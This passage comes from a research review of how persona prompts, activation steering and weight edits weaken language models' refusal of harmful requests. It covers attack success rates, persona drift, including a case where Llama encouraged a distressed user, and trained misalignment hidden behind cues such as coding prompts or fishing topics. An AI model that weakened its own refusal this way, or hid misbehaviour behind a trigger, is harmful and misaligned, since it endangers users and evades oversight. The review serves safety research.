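|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 81.0% | 40.7% | 60.9% | +20.2 | −0.2 |
| Conscientiousness | 77.2% | 29.5% | 53.4% | +23.9 | −18.0 |
| Extraversion | 48.0% | 62.5% | 55.3% | −7.3 | −7.7 |
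| Agreeableness | 72.3% | 45.3% | 58.8% | +13.5 | −4.3 |
| Neuroticism | 8.7% | 62.5% | 35.6% | −26.9 | +12.7 |

The reversal is simplest to see in the directional part, which changes sign between prompting and steering for conscientiousness, agreeableness and neuroticism but hardly changes for extraversion. Under steering, the further a trait vector points away from refusal, the larger its directional part, with a correlation of about 0.97 over the five traits. Five points are too few to establish a general rule, but they support Li and colleagues' explanation of why some traits are more dangerous than their opposites.

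For every trait, steering in either direction raised the ASR, and alignment with refusal does not explain this shared increase. If steering had a purely linear effect on the ASR, opposite vectors would move it equally far in opposite directions, and the average ASR across the two would stay near 3.3%.

The shared part can overstate general disturbance, though, because an ASR can't fall below zero. Suppose that Llama's ASR had been 77.2% with high conscientiousness and 0% with low conscientiousness. The formula would still give a shared part of 38.6%, even though only one direction raised the ASR. A more cautious measure is how far the ASR in the safer direction exceeded the baseline. That was 26.2 points for conscientiousness and between 37 and 45 points for openness, extraversion and agreeableness, but only 5.4 points for neuroticism.

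The calculation also doesn't show what causes the increase that both directions share. Any strong character, or any steering of this size, might weaken Llama's usual role as a safe assistant. Llama Guard may also have flagged some incoherent text in both directions. A random vector of the same length would help separate these explanations, but Li and colleagues did not test one. Korznikov and colleagues' random vectors had a much smaller effect on the same model, which suggests that the size of the steering alone isn't enough, but their setup was different.

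### Reasoning models

Li and colleagues also tested ten of the personas on two models that write out their reasoning before responding, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and QwQ-32B. They used 160 requests for each persona and method, and a steering coefficient of 4 instead of 1.

| Model | Persona prompt | Persona prompt with examples | Steering | Neutral persona in the steering test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
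| DeepSeek-R1-Distill | 21.5% | 14.3% | 22.4% | 28.8% |
| QwQ-32B | 23.3% | 7.3% | 9.3% | 9.4% |

Persona prompts still weakened refusal in both reasoning models. In QwQ, steering left the ASR at the neutral level, as it did in Gemma. DeepSeek's average ASR was about the same under steering as under prompting, but individual personas differed widely. The conscientious and agreeable persona reached 60.0% when steered and 6.3% when prompted, while the low-conscientiousness persona reached 9.4% when steered and 21.5% when prompted.

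Li and colleagues attribute DeepSeek's 28.8% ASR with the neutral persona to the higher coefficient, which they say raised the ASR whatever the persona. But in their formula, the neutral persona has no trait vectors for the coefficient to multiply. Unless they added something they don't describe, the coefficient had no effect here and 28.8% is the model's ordinary rate in that test. The nine steered personas averaged 21.7%, so steering would have made DeepSeek slightly safer on average, although the conscientious and agreeable persona would still be a clear exception. That would fit poorly with the paper's claim that steering sharply increases the risk in this model.

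A smaller test with a coefficient of 1 gave 51.2% for the conscientious and agreeable persona and 33.8% for the low-conscientiousness one. The reversal therefore doesn't depend on the stronger setting. That test covered only four of the eight areas of harm, including cybersecurity and violence, so its percentages aren't directly comparable with those at a coefficient of 4.

To see why QwQ resisted steering better than DeepSeek, Li and colleagues searched both models' reasoning for phrases that recall a safety policy or correct an earlier plan to comply. These phrases appeared more often in QwQ's reasoning, even though DeepSeek's was longer. They treat this explanation as a hypothesis, since matching phrases is a crude way to find out what a model's reasoning does.

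### Steering the model's view of the user

An earlier paper, *Who's asking?* (Ghandeharioun, Yuan and colleagues, 2024), also found steering stronger than prompting, but it changed the persona of the user instead of the model's own. It tested whether Llama 2 13B would answer harmful requests more readily if the model took the user to be, for example, altruistic or selfish.

Llama 2 refused AdvBench's blunt requests, so the researchers had another language model rewrite them to sound less obviously harmful. Without a persona, Llama 2 answered or began to answer 39 of 100 rewritten requests. About a tenth of the rewrites were no longer harmful, so some of those answers were legitimate.

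For prompting, the team put about 100 first-person statements before each request, such as "I value intellectual integrity" for a curious user. For steering, they turned the statements into yes-or-no questions and subtracted the activations for "no" from those for "yes". They then added this vector to the model's activations or subtracted it from them. The table shows the percentage of requests that the model answered.

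| User persona | Prompted | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curious | 46 | 39 | 34 |
| Altruistic | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Power-avoidant | 39 | 41 | 35 |
| Law-abiding | 35 | 38 | 34 |
| Close-minded | 28 | 31 | 48 |
| Selfish | 27 | 23 | 53 |
| Power-seeking | 26 | 30 | 42 |
| Unlawful | 13 | 32 | 48 |
| Prefers coffee to tea | 42 | 45 | 40 |

The highest response rate was 53% with steering and 46% with prompting. Ghandeharioun and colleagues conclude that steering is significantly more effective, but the 53% came from subtracting the "selfish" vector, for which they had no equivalent prompt. The gap was much smaller when they compared prompting a persona with adding the same persona's vector. Across the eight personas other than the coffee drinker, the average response rate was 31.5% with prompting and 34.0% with steering, both below the 39% baseline.

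Subtracting a vector also has effects that are hard to attribute to the persona. A user who isn't selfish should resemble an altruistic one, yet subtracting "selfish" gave 53% and adding "altruistic" gave 38%. Ghandeharioun and colleagues suggest that the yes-or-no format affects the vectors, so the two directions don't mirror each other. Adding the coffee vector, a control, gave 45%, more than adding any of the four benevolent personas.

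The team also chose where to steer by trying alternate layers and keeping the one with the highest response rate on the evaluation itself. They did not tune the prompts this way, which gave steering an advantage. With 100 requests, each percentage has a sampling error of about 5 points. The judge counted any willingness to answer as a success, even if the response was not useful. The team confirmed that the vectors changed how the model described the user, but did not match the strength of steering and prompting. A preliminary test on Gemma 7B compared vectors with each other but not with prompts.

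To explain the change, the team fed some of the steered activations back into the model and had it describe the user's motives. When the "selfish" vector was subtracted, the model interpreted harmful requests as innocent. For example, it described a request for misinformation as a thought experiment for readers. The model seems to have answered more often because it interpreted the user's motives more charitably.

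The two studies therefore measure different things. More compliance is roughly what we should expect when the user is kind, since that gives the model some reason to read an ambiguous request charitably. The compliance of Li and colleagues' steered Llama is much more surprising, because a kind model should care about the people its answer might hurt.

The two effects could still overlap. Li and colleagues added their vectors at every token position, including the user's request, so steering toward kindness might have changed how Llama represented the user as well as how it behaved. Neither team tested this. Steering only while the model writes its response could test it.

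## How do weight-edited personas rank against prompted and steered ones?

A limited search found no study that gives a model the same persona by all three methods and measures refusal, so how weight edits rank is still unknown. In studies that compare how strongly each method expresses a trait, prompting and weight edits usually have a stronger effect than steering, but a stronger trait doesn't necessarily weaken refusal more.

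### Comparisons of prompting, steering and fine-tuning

Bas and Novak planned to compare all three methods on 50 behaviours, with 1,000 test prompts for each, but their results cover only prompting and steering. They retitled the paper *What Can We Actually Steer?* in January 2026, and the new abstract doesn't mention fine-tuning either.

Whether steering or prompting worked better depended on the behaviour. Steering Llama-3.1-8B toward personality traits scored 90.8 out of 100 for trait expression, compared with 87.9 for prompting. For misaligned behaviours such as deception, steering scored 71.3 and prompting 69.4. Steering did much worse than prompting on public figures such as Marie Curie (51.4 against 89.1) and on archetypes such as a pirate (67.1 against 88.7). Bas and Novak argue that a vector can shift a model's disposition but can't supply the facts that a particular character needs.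 Steered responses were also less relevant to the question, with an average relevance score of 44.0, compared with about 80 for prompting.

Bas and Novak also treated refusals as missing data in their scoring, but they don't say whether they mean refusals by the tested model or by the judge. If they mean the tested model's refusals, the trait scores leave out the responses that a study of refusal would count.

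Handa, Wu and colleagues (2025) reported results for all three methods in *Personality as a Probe for LLM Evaluation*. They prompted the model with examples of all the Big Five traits, followed by an instruction to adopt one. For the weight edits, they trained a LoRA adapter on responses high in that trait. They extracted the steering vectors from pairs of high-trait and low-trait responses.

The table averages the published figures over the five traits. Each figure is the change from that method's own baseline. A classifier scored trait expression from 0 to 1. MMLU is a general knowledge test, and GAIA tests practical tasks for AI assistants.

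| Model | Method | Trait expression | MMLU (points) | GAIA (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | Prompting | +0.69 | −7 | +8 |
| Gemma-2-2B | Steering | +0.39 | −26 | −7 |
| Gemma-2-2B | LoRA | +0.74 | −7 | −6 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | Prompting | +0.65 | −2 | −2 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | LoRA | +0.75 | −1 | +2 |

LoRA had the highest average in both models, but only because of agreeableness. In Llama, it raised that trait by 0.95, compared with 0.32 for prompting. Across the other four traits, prompting was slightly ahead in both models. The classifier came from the same earlier study as LoRA's training data, which may have favoured LoRA if the classifier had learned that dataset's style.

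Handa and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning reduces capability more than prompting does. That holds for Gemma on GAIA, but the two methods lowered its MMLU scores by about the same amount, and neither reduced Llama's capability much. Steering was the weakest method in Gemma and lowered MMLU scores the most, with a 45-point drop for agreeableness. The results table has no steering figures for Llama.

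The closest measure to safety was BBQ, which tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when a question doesn't give enough information to answer. Steering moved Gemma's bias score by up to 29.7 points, LoRA by up to 22.3, and prompting by at most 7.3. These shifts went in both directions, and a model's reliance on stereotypes is weak evidence of whether it would refuse a harmful request.

### Weight arithmetic against steering

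A developer can scale a weight delta and add it to a model or subtract it, much like a steering vector. In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) compared several such deltas with steering on the traits of evil, hallucination and sycophancy.

Their experiment comes close to producing the same persona with all three methods. They first gave Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B system prompts that brought out a trait or suppressed it. They then computed a steering vector from the difference between the activations on the two sets of responses, and obtained a weight delta by fine-tuning the model on the trait responses. The steered and weight-edited personas therefore both came from the prompted one.

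They also tested two other kinds of delta. Contrastive weight steering, which Fierro and Roger introduced in 2025, fine-tunes one copy of the model on the trait and another on its opposite, then takes the difference between them. Perin and colleagues' own method needs no training and builds the delta from the steering vector:

ΔW = αsqᵀ

For an input x, the edit adds α(q·x)s to the layer's output, where s is the steering vector scaled to length one, α sets the strength, and q is a vector calculated from the original weights and the average input to the edited layer. The edit adds the same direction as steering, but in an amount that depends on the input.

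The table shows a judge's ratings, from 0 to 100, of how strongly the model expressed each trait. For steering and the weight edits, the team chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that kept coherence at 70 or above. The prompting scores come from a separate part of the study, in which the team gave the trait prompts to the unedited models.

| Model | Trait | No persona | Prompting | Steering | Fine-tuned delta | Contrastive delta | Training-free delta |
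|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Evil | 0 | 95 | 14 | 96 | 91 | 63 |
| Llama | Hallucination | 17 | 98 | 62 | 95 | 99 | 99 |
| Llama | Sycophancy | 4 | 92 | 64 | 90 | 87 | 95 |
| Qwen | Evil | 0 | 70 | 9 | 74 | 66 | 62 |
| Qwen | Hallucination | 11 | 80 | 89 | 74 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen | Sycophancy | 4 | 65 | 90 | 60 | 91 | 90 |

The order of the methods differed between Llama and Qwen, even with the same traits and judge. In Llama, prompting and the fine-tuned delta produced the traits nearly equally strongly, and steering was much weaker. In Qwen, steering produced stronger hallucination and sycophancy than either of the other methods.

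Steering may have been at a disadvantage, because the team applied it at one layer and the training-free delta at 6 to 17 layers. When they applied both only at layer 16 in Llama, the delta still gave more trait expression for a given MMLU score. They attribute this to writing the change into the weights. It may also be because the shift the delta causes varies with the input, but they did not test this.

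If that push differs in size for harmful requests, the same persona vector could weaken refusal by different amounts when applied to the weights and when applied to the activations. Perin and colleagues warn that even benign edits may weaken safety training, but they measured only trait expression, coherence and general ability. Adding harmful requests to their experiment would provide much of the missing comparison.

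Some weight edits lowered Llama's score on GSM8K's mathematics problems substantially, from 77.1% to 36.1% with the contrastive delta for hallucination and to 60.0% with the fine-tuned delta for evil. Steering never lowered either model's score by more than 7 points. A refusal test on these models would therefore have to distinguish willingness to answer from damage to the model.

### Several traits at once, and traits in reverse

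In *Personality Vector*, Sun, Baek and Kim (2025) compared weight deltas with prompting and with a method that turns individual neurons up or down while the model runs. Like steering, the neuron method changes activations, but it doesn't add a vector. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to make ten deltas, one for the high end and one for the low end of each Big Five trait, using 10,000 dialogues for each delta.

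For single traits, the weight deltas had a wide range. Depending on the scale of the delta, the model scored from 1.1 to 4.9 out of 5 for agreeableness, compared with 3.0 to 4.2 for the neuron method. The ranking also depends on how the tester measures a trait. When the team set all five traits at once, prompting matched the intended profile best on a personality questionnaire, with an average correlation of 0.83, compared with 0.65 for the best way of combining weight deltas and 0.43 for the neuron method. In the style of the model's writing, weight deltas and prompting were about equal, at 0.30 and 0.29.

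Sun and colleagues also subtracted the deltas to see whether the opposite trait would appear. They write that subtracting a low-trait delta raised the trait, but their published scores fell for all five traits. Agreeableness, for example, dropped from 4.24 to 3.60 when they subtracted the delta for low agreeableness. The ten deltas overlap considerably, and they suggest that each contains general conversational habits as well as its trait. If what the deltas share also weakens refusal, as fine-tuning on harmless data can, a weight-edited persona could refuse less for reasons unrelated to its character.

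### When two methods pull in opposite directions

Perin and colleagues also subtracted each trait from models whose system prompts elicited it. With an evil prompt, Llama scored 95 for evil. Subtracting the steering vector lowered the score to 59, while subtracting the fine-tuned delta lowered it to 9 and the training-free delta to less than 1. *Linear Personality Probing and Steering in LLMs* (2025) found that explicit personality cues in a prompt consistently overrode Big Five steering vectors.

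These results suggest that a weight edit can override a prompt more reliably than steering can. Steering still worked well in Qwen, where it cut the prompted evil score from 70 to 13. A low trait score can also come from a broken model. The contrastive delta against hallucination lowered Llama's trait score from 98 to 3, but the model's GSM8K score fell to 0.3%.

### The refusal results side by side

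The table puts refusal results from separate studies together, for models with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

| Method | Study | Model | Persona | Requests | Judge | Baseline | With persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 24 Big Five personas | About 380 in eight areas | Llama Guard 3 | 3.3% unsafe | 17.3% unsafe |
| Steering | Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 24 Big Five personas | About 380 in eight areas | Llama Guard 3 | 3.3% unsafe | 61.8% unsafe |
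| Prompting | Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 24 Big Five personas | About 380 in eight areas | Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% unsafe | 25.2% unsafe |
| Steering | Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-9B | 24 Big Five personas | About 380 in eight areas | Llama Guard 3 | 2.8% unsafe | 9.4% unsafe |
| Steering | Zhong and Li | Llama-3.1-8B | Compliant persona | 313 from StrongREJECT | Refusal phrases | 97.4% refused | 1.6% refused |
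| Full fine-tuning | Zhao and colleagues | LLaMA-3-8B | 95 characters | AdvBench | GPT-4o | 98.5% refused | 74.8% refused |
| Full fine-tuning | Zhao and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | Ten characters | AdvBench | GPT-4o | 99.0% refused | 88.2% refused |

Refusal and harmful compliance aren't interchangeable measures. In Zhong and Li's experiment, refusal fell by about 96 points while harmful compliance rose by only 41. Converting Zhao and colleagues' 74.8% into 25.2% of requests not refused is therefore not enough to place fine-tuning between prompting and steering in Llama.

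The studies also used different personas, and the choice of persona matters more than the choice of method. The most and least dangerous characters were more than 70 points apart in both Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models and Li and colleagues' steered Llama, so either method could rank first depending on which characters were tested.

The strength of the persona matters just as much, since the steering result for Llama depends heavily on the coefficient. No study has found the coefficient at which a steered model expresses a character as strongly as Zhao and colleagues' fine-tuned models did. The figures for those fine-tuned models also include any loss of refusal caused by fine-tuning itself, which the prompting rows don't include.

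Tang and colleagues' fine-tuning results don't fill the gap, because they have no baseline from the original models.

### Why a stronger trait need not mean fewer refusals

Measurements of trait expression can't replace the missing refusal data either, because testers usually measure traits on ordinary questions, where the model has nothing to refuse. A model can be rude, boastful or cruel in those answers and still refuse to help with a crime.

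Refusal can also change when the trait barely does, as happened when Tang and colleagues added the hallucination vector during training. The default assistant that Gilg and colleagues steered also complied with many harmful requests without sounding evil.

A change can lower refusal without expressing any trait. When *Steering Externalities* repeated its refusal test with a second judge, a Mistral model trained to grade answers to harmful requests, steering toward JSON output lowered the refusal rate in every model tested, though by less than steering toward compliance did. LoRA expresses traits more strongly than steering, but that is no reason to expect it to lower refusal more.

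## Which losses of refusal last?

When a persona prompt weakens refusal, the effect tends to shrink over a long, harmless conversation and should end when the conversation does. The effect of a weight edit should last until someone changes the weights again. Further training may not remove it completely, because a particular cue can still trigger trained misbehaviour even when the model passes ordinary tests. However, most of the evidence on persistence concerns a model's character or general misbehaviour, and little of it comes from counting refusals.

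### Four senses of lasting

A loss of refusal can last through a long conversation, survive attempts to break the persona, remain after someone removes the persona, or survive further training of the model. The same method can last in one of these senses but not another. For example, a persona prompt ends with the conversation, but anyone can paste the same text into the retrained model.

The table marks each answer as measured or inferred. Inferred answers follow from how a method works, but none of the studies below tested them.

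| Sense | Prompted persona | Steered persona | Weight-edited persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long conversation | Refusal returns if the conversation is harmless (measured) | Loss continues while the vector is on (inferred) | Loss continues (inferred) |
| Attempts to break the persona | Character often breaks (measured, but not refusal) | Varies by model (measured, but not refusal) | Character usually holds (measured, but not refusal) |
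| Removal | Refusal returns in a new conversation (inferred) | Refusal returns in a new conversation (inferred) | Loss stays until someone changes the weights (inferred) |
| Later training | Safety training can shrink the loss (measured) | Vector may work differently on the new weights (inferred) | Misbehaviour shrinks but can survive under a cue (measured, but not refusal) |

### Prompted personas over 100 rounds

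*Persistent Personas?* tested seven models in conversations of just over 100 rounds, each with one user message and one response. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen 3 and Llama-Nemotron, plus Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each model played eight fictional characters described in the system prompt, including the computer HAL 9000, the vampire Lestat and Gaston. It also held the same conversations without a persona, as a baseline.

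Half of the conversations were interviews about the character's life and opinions. In the other half, the user made ordinary requests, such as for a shortbread recipe or a travel plan. The researchers recorded each conversation once, cut it off at ten evenly spaced points and added each XSTest request separately at each point. The first point was before the conversation began, and the second was after about 11 rounds.

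At the start, models with a persona refused fewer unsafe requests than the baseline. At every later point they refused significantly more than at the start, and in longer conversations their refusal rates reached or passed the baseline. The paper charts these rates but doesn't list the values. Few real conversations last 100 rounds, so the rise by round 11 matters more for ordinary use than the results at the end.

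Refusal rose less in larger models. The researchers sorted the models into three size groups and found that the rise was 8.75 points smaller for each step up in size (95% confidence interval 3.9 to 13.6). The gap between persona and baseline also narrowed by 5.1 points per step, so the larger models probably had less refusal to regain. Because Gemini was the only model in the top group, some of this trend may reflect features of Gemini other than its size.

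These figures measure refusal more reliably than harm. The automated judge agreed with a human on 49 of 50 responses, but it counted any attempt to address a request as a non-refusal, even a joke. Asked how to snipe a local politician, a small Gemma model playing Michael Scott, the manager in *The Office*, talked about exposing the politician's failings, which gave no help with the shooting. Some of the refusal that personas lost at the start may therefore have been replaced by harmless banter.

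### Did refusal return because the persona faded?

The researchers found that models became more like their usual selves as the conversation went on. By the last round, the number of word groups that distinguished the characters from the baseline had fallen by 41%. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) cites a similar result from 2024, in which LLaMA-2-70B drifted significantly within eight rounds of talking to itself. One proposed cause, according to *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026), is attention decay, in which the system prompt has less influence relative to later text as the conversation grows.

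The characters' fading does not fully explain why refusal rose. Characters became less convincing from about round 7 in the task conversations and only in the final rounds of the interviews, yet refusal of unsafe requests rose more in the interviews.

Another possible explanation is that the interviews made the models more reluctant to answer anything that sounded dangerous. False refusals rose during the interviews and fell during the task conversations. For example, Gemma, playing the witch Mary Sibley, described how to stage a massacre for a television show when there was no earlier conversation, but refused after 102 rounds of interview. The interview questions about core values and doing good in the world might have encouraged caution, but the researchers did not test this.

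Whether refusal returns also depends on the conversation being harmless. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) found that models that refused harmful requests at first became much more likely to comply when a hostile user kept pressing them.

### Drift away from the default assistant

A model can also move away from its usual character without a persona prompt. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues studied this in Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B in *The Assistant Axis* (2026). They computed the axis by subtracting the average activation for role-played characters from the average for the default assistant. A response's position on this axis shows how closely the model resembles its usual self.

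Other language models played the users in conversations of up to 15 rounds. The tested models stayed close to the assistant persona when the conversation was about coding or writing. They drifted away from it when the user sought emotional support or discussed the nature of AI.

The user's latest message mattered more than the model's previous position on the axis. The message's content explained 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next response fell, but only 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its last response. A change of subject may therefore be enough to bring the assistant back. But the user's messages also depended on the earlier conversation, so this analysis can't fully separate the effects of the two.

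Drift can have serious consequences that a refusal rate does not measure. In one conversation, Llama gradually took on the role of companion to a simulated user in distress, then encouraged the user's wish to leave the world behind. The user never made the kind of harmful request that appears in AdvBench or StrongREJECT.

To test whether drift is linked to harmful answers, Lu and colleagues gave the models 275 roles and asked an unrelated question under each, followed by a harmful one. When the first response was further from the assistant on the axis, the second tended to be more harmful. The correlations were 0.39 to 0.52, so position on the axis accounts for only about 15% to 27% of the variation in harmfulness. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers. The role description was also still in the context, so it could have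 caused both the distance and the harm.

In *Persistent Personas?*, ordinary tasks gradually weakened the character set by the prompt, and Lu and colleagues reported a similar change in one conversation. Qwen, prompted to play a broker of inside information, answered several unethical questions. After a series of ordinary requests for explanations, its activations returned to the assistant's range, and it refused a question about obtaining a fake passport in half of the repeated runs. This is only one example, and Qwen might have refused the passport question more often than the earlier ones even without the ordinary requests.

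In *Persistent Personas?*, 100 rounds of interview questions about a persona's background raised refusal. This is harder to reconcile with the finding that asking the broker about its background moved Qwen away from the assistant, which might be expected to keep refusal low. The studies used different models and measures, but the conflict is a reason to count refusals directly rather than infer them from closeness to the assistant.

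### Holding a model in place

Lu and colleagues also used steering to stop drift. Their method, activation capping, changes the activation only when it falls too far from the assistant:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the assistant axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the model's position along it, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If the position is above τ, the minimum is 0 and nothing changes. For example, if v has length one, τ is 5 and the position is 3, the minimum is −2, so the formula adds 2v and raises the position to 5.

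Capping reduced harmful responses to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama without lowering their overall scores on four capability tests. The team chose the layers and threshold using these same tests, so the result may be somewhat optimistic.

When the researchers replayed the long conversations with capping, the harmful behaviour did not develop. This is indirect evidence that steering can keep working throughout a conversation, because it is reapplied at every token. The effect of a vector that weakens refusal might last in the same way, but none of these studies measured refusal under such a vector over many rounds.

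### Against attempts to break the persona

Fine-tuned characters are usually harder to break than prompted or steered ones. *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) compared the methods using 11 personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, on Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-3-4B.

Their training has two stages. In the first, which they call distillation, the model learns to prefer responses from a larger model playing the character over its own ordinary responses. In the second, the model generates 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, then trains on them. This adds details about the character that the original description lacked.

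The researchers tested whether the personas persisted when the model was told to drop the role-play and respond naturally. They used eight such instructions with 500 ordinary prompts, and a classifier tried to identify the persona from each response. Prompted personas often reverted to the usual assistant. Steered personas persisted much better in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The two fine-tuned versions had the highest average scores across the models, and the version with both stages scored higher than the one with distillation alone. The paper shows these scores only in a chart.

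In a second test, the original model answered a question, then the fine-tuned model took over and responded to "Tell me more." The table gives the classifier's F1 score (1 is perfect), which combines how many of each persona's responses it finds with how often its labels are right. The other rows show how often a judge found the fully trained character more coherent than a prompted or steered one.

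| Measure | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up in character, distillation only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Follow-up in character, both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than prompting | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

A single answer in the usual assistant's voice pulled some of the distilled models out of character, so weight edits can also lose some of their effect within a conversation. The second stage of training prevented most of this. The coherence results need some caution because the judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the larger model whose responses the characters learned to imitate.

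Maiya and colleagues measured whether the character persisted, not whether the model refused harmful requests. A model can stay in character and still refuse. When asked where to buy steroids, several of their Llama characters declined in their own styles; the sarcastic one joked about the user's plans to become Arnold Schwarzenegger. A villain character that persists despite instructions to drop the act might also keep answering harmful requests, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

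A developer might instead try to restore refusal with a safety prompt. Hu and colleagues' safety-monitor prompt had no effect on two reasoning models that had stopped refusing after further training, but that training was not meant to create a persona. ROSE, which also requires no retraining, worked better on Zhao and colleagues' role-play models.

### After the persona is removed

Removing a persona prompt or steering vector should restore the original refusal rate in a new conversation, but its effect on the rest of the same conversation is less certain. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* suggests that a model's earlier unsafe responses may make further compliance more likely. In a follow-up test, Maiya and colleagues found a similar effect in the other direction, with earlier answers in the assistant persona making the model more likely to return to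 it. A direct test would remove the persona halfway through a conversation and count refusals before and after.

A weight edit is easy to reverse for someone who still has the original model or the exact weight delta:

W' − ΔW = W

A user can restore the original model by detaching a LoRA adapter. Someone who downloads only the edited model, with the weight changes already merged in, can't recover the original from that file and would have to find a copy or train the model again.

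### Through later training

Further training can greatly reduce misbehaviour without removing it entirely. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) first trained GPT-4o on insecure code, which made it give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They then trained it on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. After all 10,000, it gave almost no misaligned answers to the usual test questions.

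The researchers then repeated the questions with a system prompt that asked for answers as Python code, the format of the bad training data. The rate of misaligned answers rose tenfold, but only to 0.41%, compared with 0% for the original model. Most of the misbehaviour had gone, and the rest appeared mainly in answers to two of the eight questions.

Mixing the good and bad examples in one round of training hid far more misalignment. When insecure code made up 20% of the data, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to less than 0.4% of the usual questions but 22.3% of those with the coding prompt. GPT-4.1 did so for less than 2.1% of the usual questions and 31.2% of those with the coding prompt. The order and amount of training both differed from the first experiment, so the comparison doesn't show which difference made the later training more effective.

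The cue can also be a topic. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes, 20% of the set, contained poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to general questions, but it gave them 8.7% of the time when a user complained of being bored on a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know the cue would probably miss the behavior, as with Su and colleagues' trigger phrase.

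These experiments measured malicious answers to open questions, not refusals of harmful requests, so they don't show whether safety training restores refusal in a weight-edited persona. But they suggest that a developer should test the repaired model with prompts that resemble the persona's training data as well as with a standard set of harmful requests.

Dubiński and colleagues got similar results when they used Alpaca for the later training, a harmless dataset that weakened refusal in Qi and colleagues' experiments. Training on Alpaca could therefore make a malicious character less noticeable while making the model more willing to answer harmful requests. Measuring both effects on the same model would show whether this happens.

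Later training can also change how much a prompted persona affects refusal, as Cao's safety tuning did. It may also strengthen or weaken the effect of a steered persona, because an existing steering vector comes from the model's old activations, and activations change when the weights do.

### A character that a safety prompt can bring back

Dubiński and colleagues also tested a persona trained with inoculation prompting, which adds a system prompt asking for the unwanted behaviour to the training examples. The model is meant to associate the behaviour with that prompt and show less of it when the prompt is removed. Preventative steering uses a vector for a similar purpose.

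The training data included 3,000 ordinary examples and 90 questions with answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as Wagner for favourite composer. All 90 questions asked for the answer in an unusual format. When asked their name, GPT-4.1 models trained on this data normally answered ChatGPT, but they answered Hitler 31% of the time when the question asked for that format.

The researchers then trained ten models with an added system prompt about adopting an unexpected character in role-play. Without that prompt, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of responses, even when the question used the unusual format. When the researchers put the prompt back, the rate was close to 100% in nine of the models. They excluded the tenth from this analysis because the method had failed in it.

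Instructing the models never to adopt an unexpected character also brought back the Hitler persona in a substantial share of responses, although this share varied widely between models. A safety prompt could therefore bring out a hidden persona if its wording resembles the prompt used in training.

Even then, the persona's name was a poor predictor of its behaviour. With the training prompt, almost every response to a question about the model's name included "Hitler", but only 13% of answers to the usual test questions were misaligned, compared with 6% without the prompt.

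## Does a result from one method predict the result from another?

A result is certain to transfer only when steering adds the same vector at every token, because a developer can then store that vector in the model's weights and the model will answer and refuse exactly as it did when steered. Prompts, steering and fine-tuning can also act on some of the same internal features, but most of the studies that show this measured traits or malicious answers, so they are weak evidence of how far refusal would fall.

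### Steering stored as a weight edit

Many parts of a neural network compute

y = Wx + b

where x is the input, W is a weight matrix, and b is the bias, a set of constants that the network adds whatever the input. If such a part writes its output to the residual stream, steering there with a fixed vector gives

y + αv = Wx + (b + αv)

The right-hand side is an ordinary layer with a new bias, b + αv. Every later layer receives the same numbers either way, so the refusal rate is the same, apart from rounding and random variation between runs.

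A two-dimensional example shows how this edit differs from a change to the matrix. Let W have rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), with b = (0, 1) and αv = (2, −2). The bias edit changes b to (2, −1). The matrix edit leaves b unchanged and adds a weight delta with rows (2, 0) and (−2, 0) to W.

| Input | Original output | Steered | Bias edit | Matrix edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 3) | (2, 5) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) | (4, 3) |
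| (0, 1) | (0, 2) | (2, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 2) |

The bias edit matches steering on both inputs, but the matrix edit matches it only on the first input and has no effect on the second. Fine-tuning usually changes matrices, so comparing a fine-tuned persona with a steered one only on harmless requests could miss a difference on harmful ones.

Steering is exactly equivalent to adding a bias only if it uses a fixed coefficient and applies at every token. Some experiments steer only while the model generates its response, whereas a new bias would also change how the model processes the request. A bias can't reproduce activation capping either, because capping depends on the current activation. Some models, including Llama, have no bias at this point in the network, so a developer would have to add one.

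Li and colleagues steered Llama at eight layers and at every token, so adding eight bias vectors to the model could reproduce the resulting high attack success rate (ASR) in every conversation without steering software. A weight edit can therefore cause any loss of refusal that constant steering can. Ordinary fine-tuning may never produce that particular edit, however, so the equivalence doesn't show how much refusal a typical fine-tuned persona loses.

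### Teaching steering to imitate a prompt

A prompt's effect on the activations is harder to store as a single vector. In *Steer Like the LLM*, Heyman and Vandeputte measure it by running the same response through the model with and without the persona prompt:

Δᵢ = aᵢ(with prompt) − aᵢ(without prompt)

Prompting would be the same as constant steering if it shifted the activations at every token in the same direction and by the same amount. The researchers found that the size of the shift varies widely, from large at some tokens to almost zero at others.

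They therefore designed a form of steering whose strength depends on the token:

h' = h + α · max(0, w·h + c) · v

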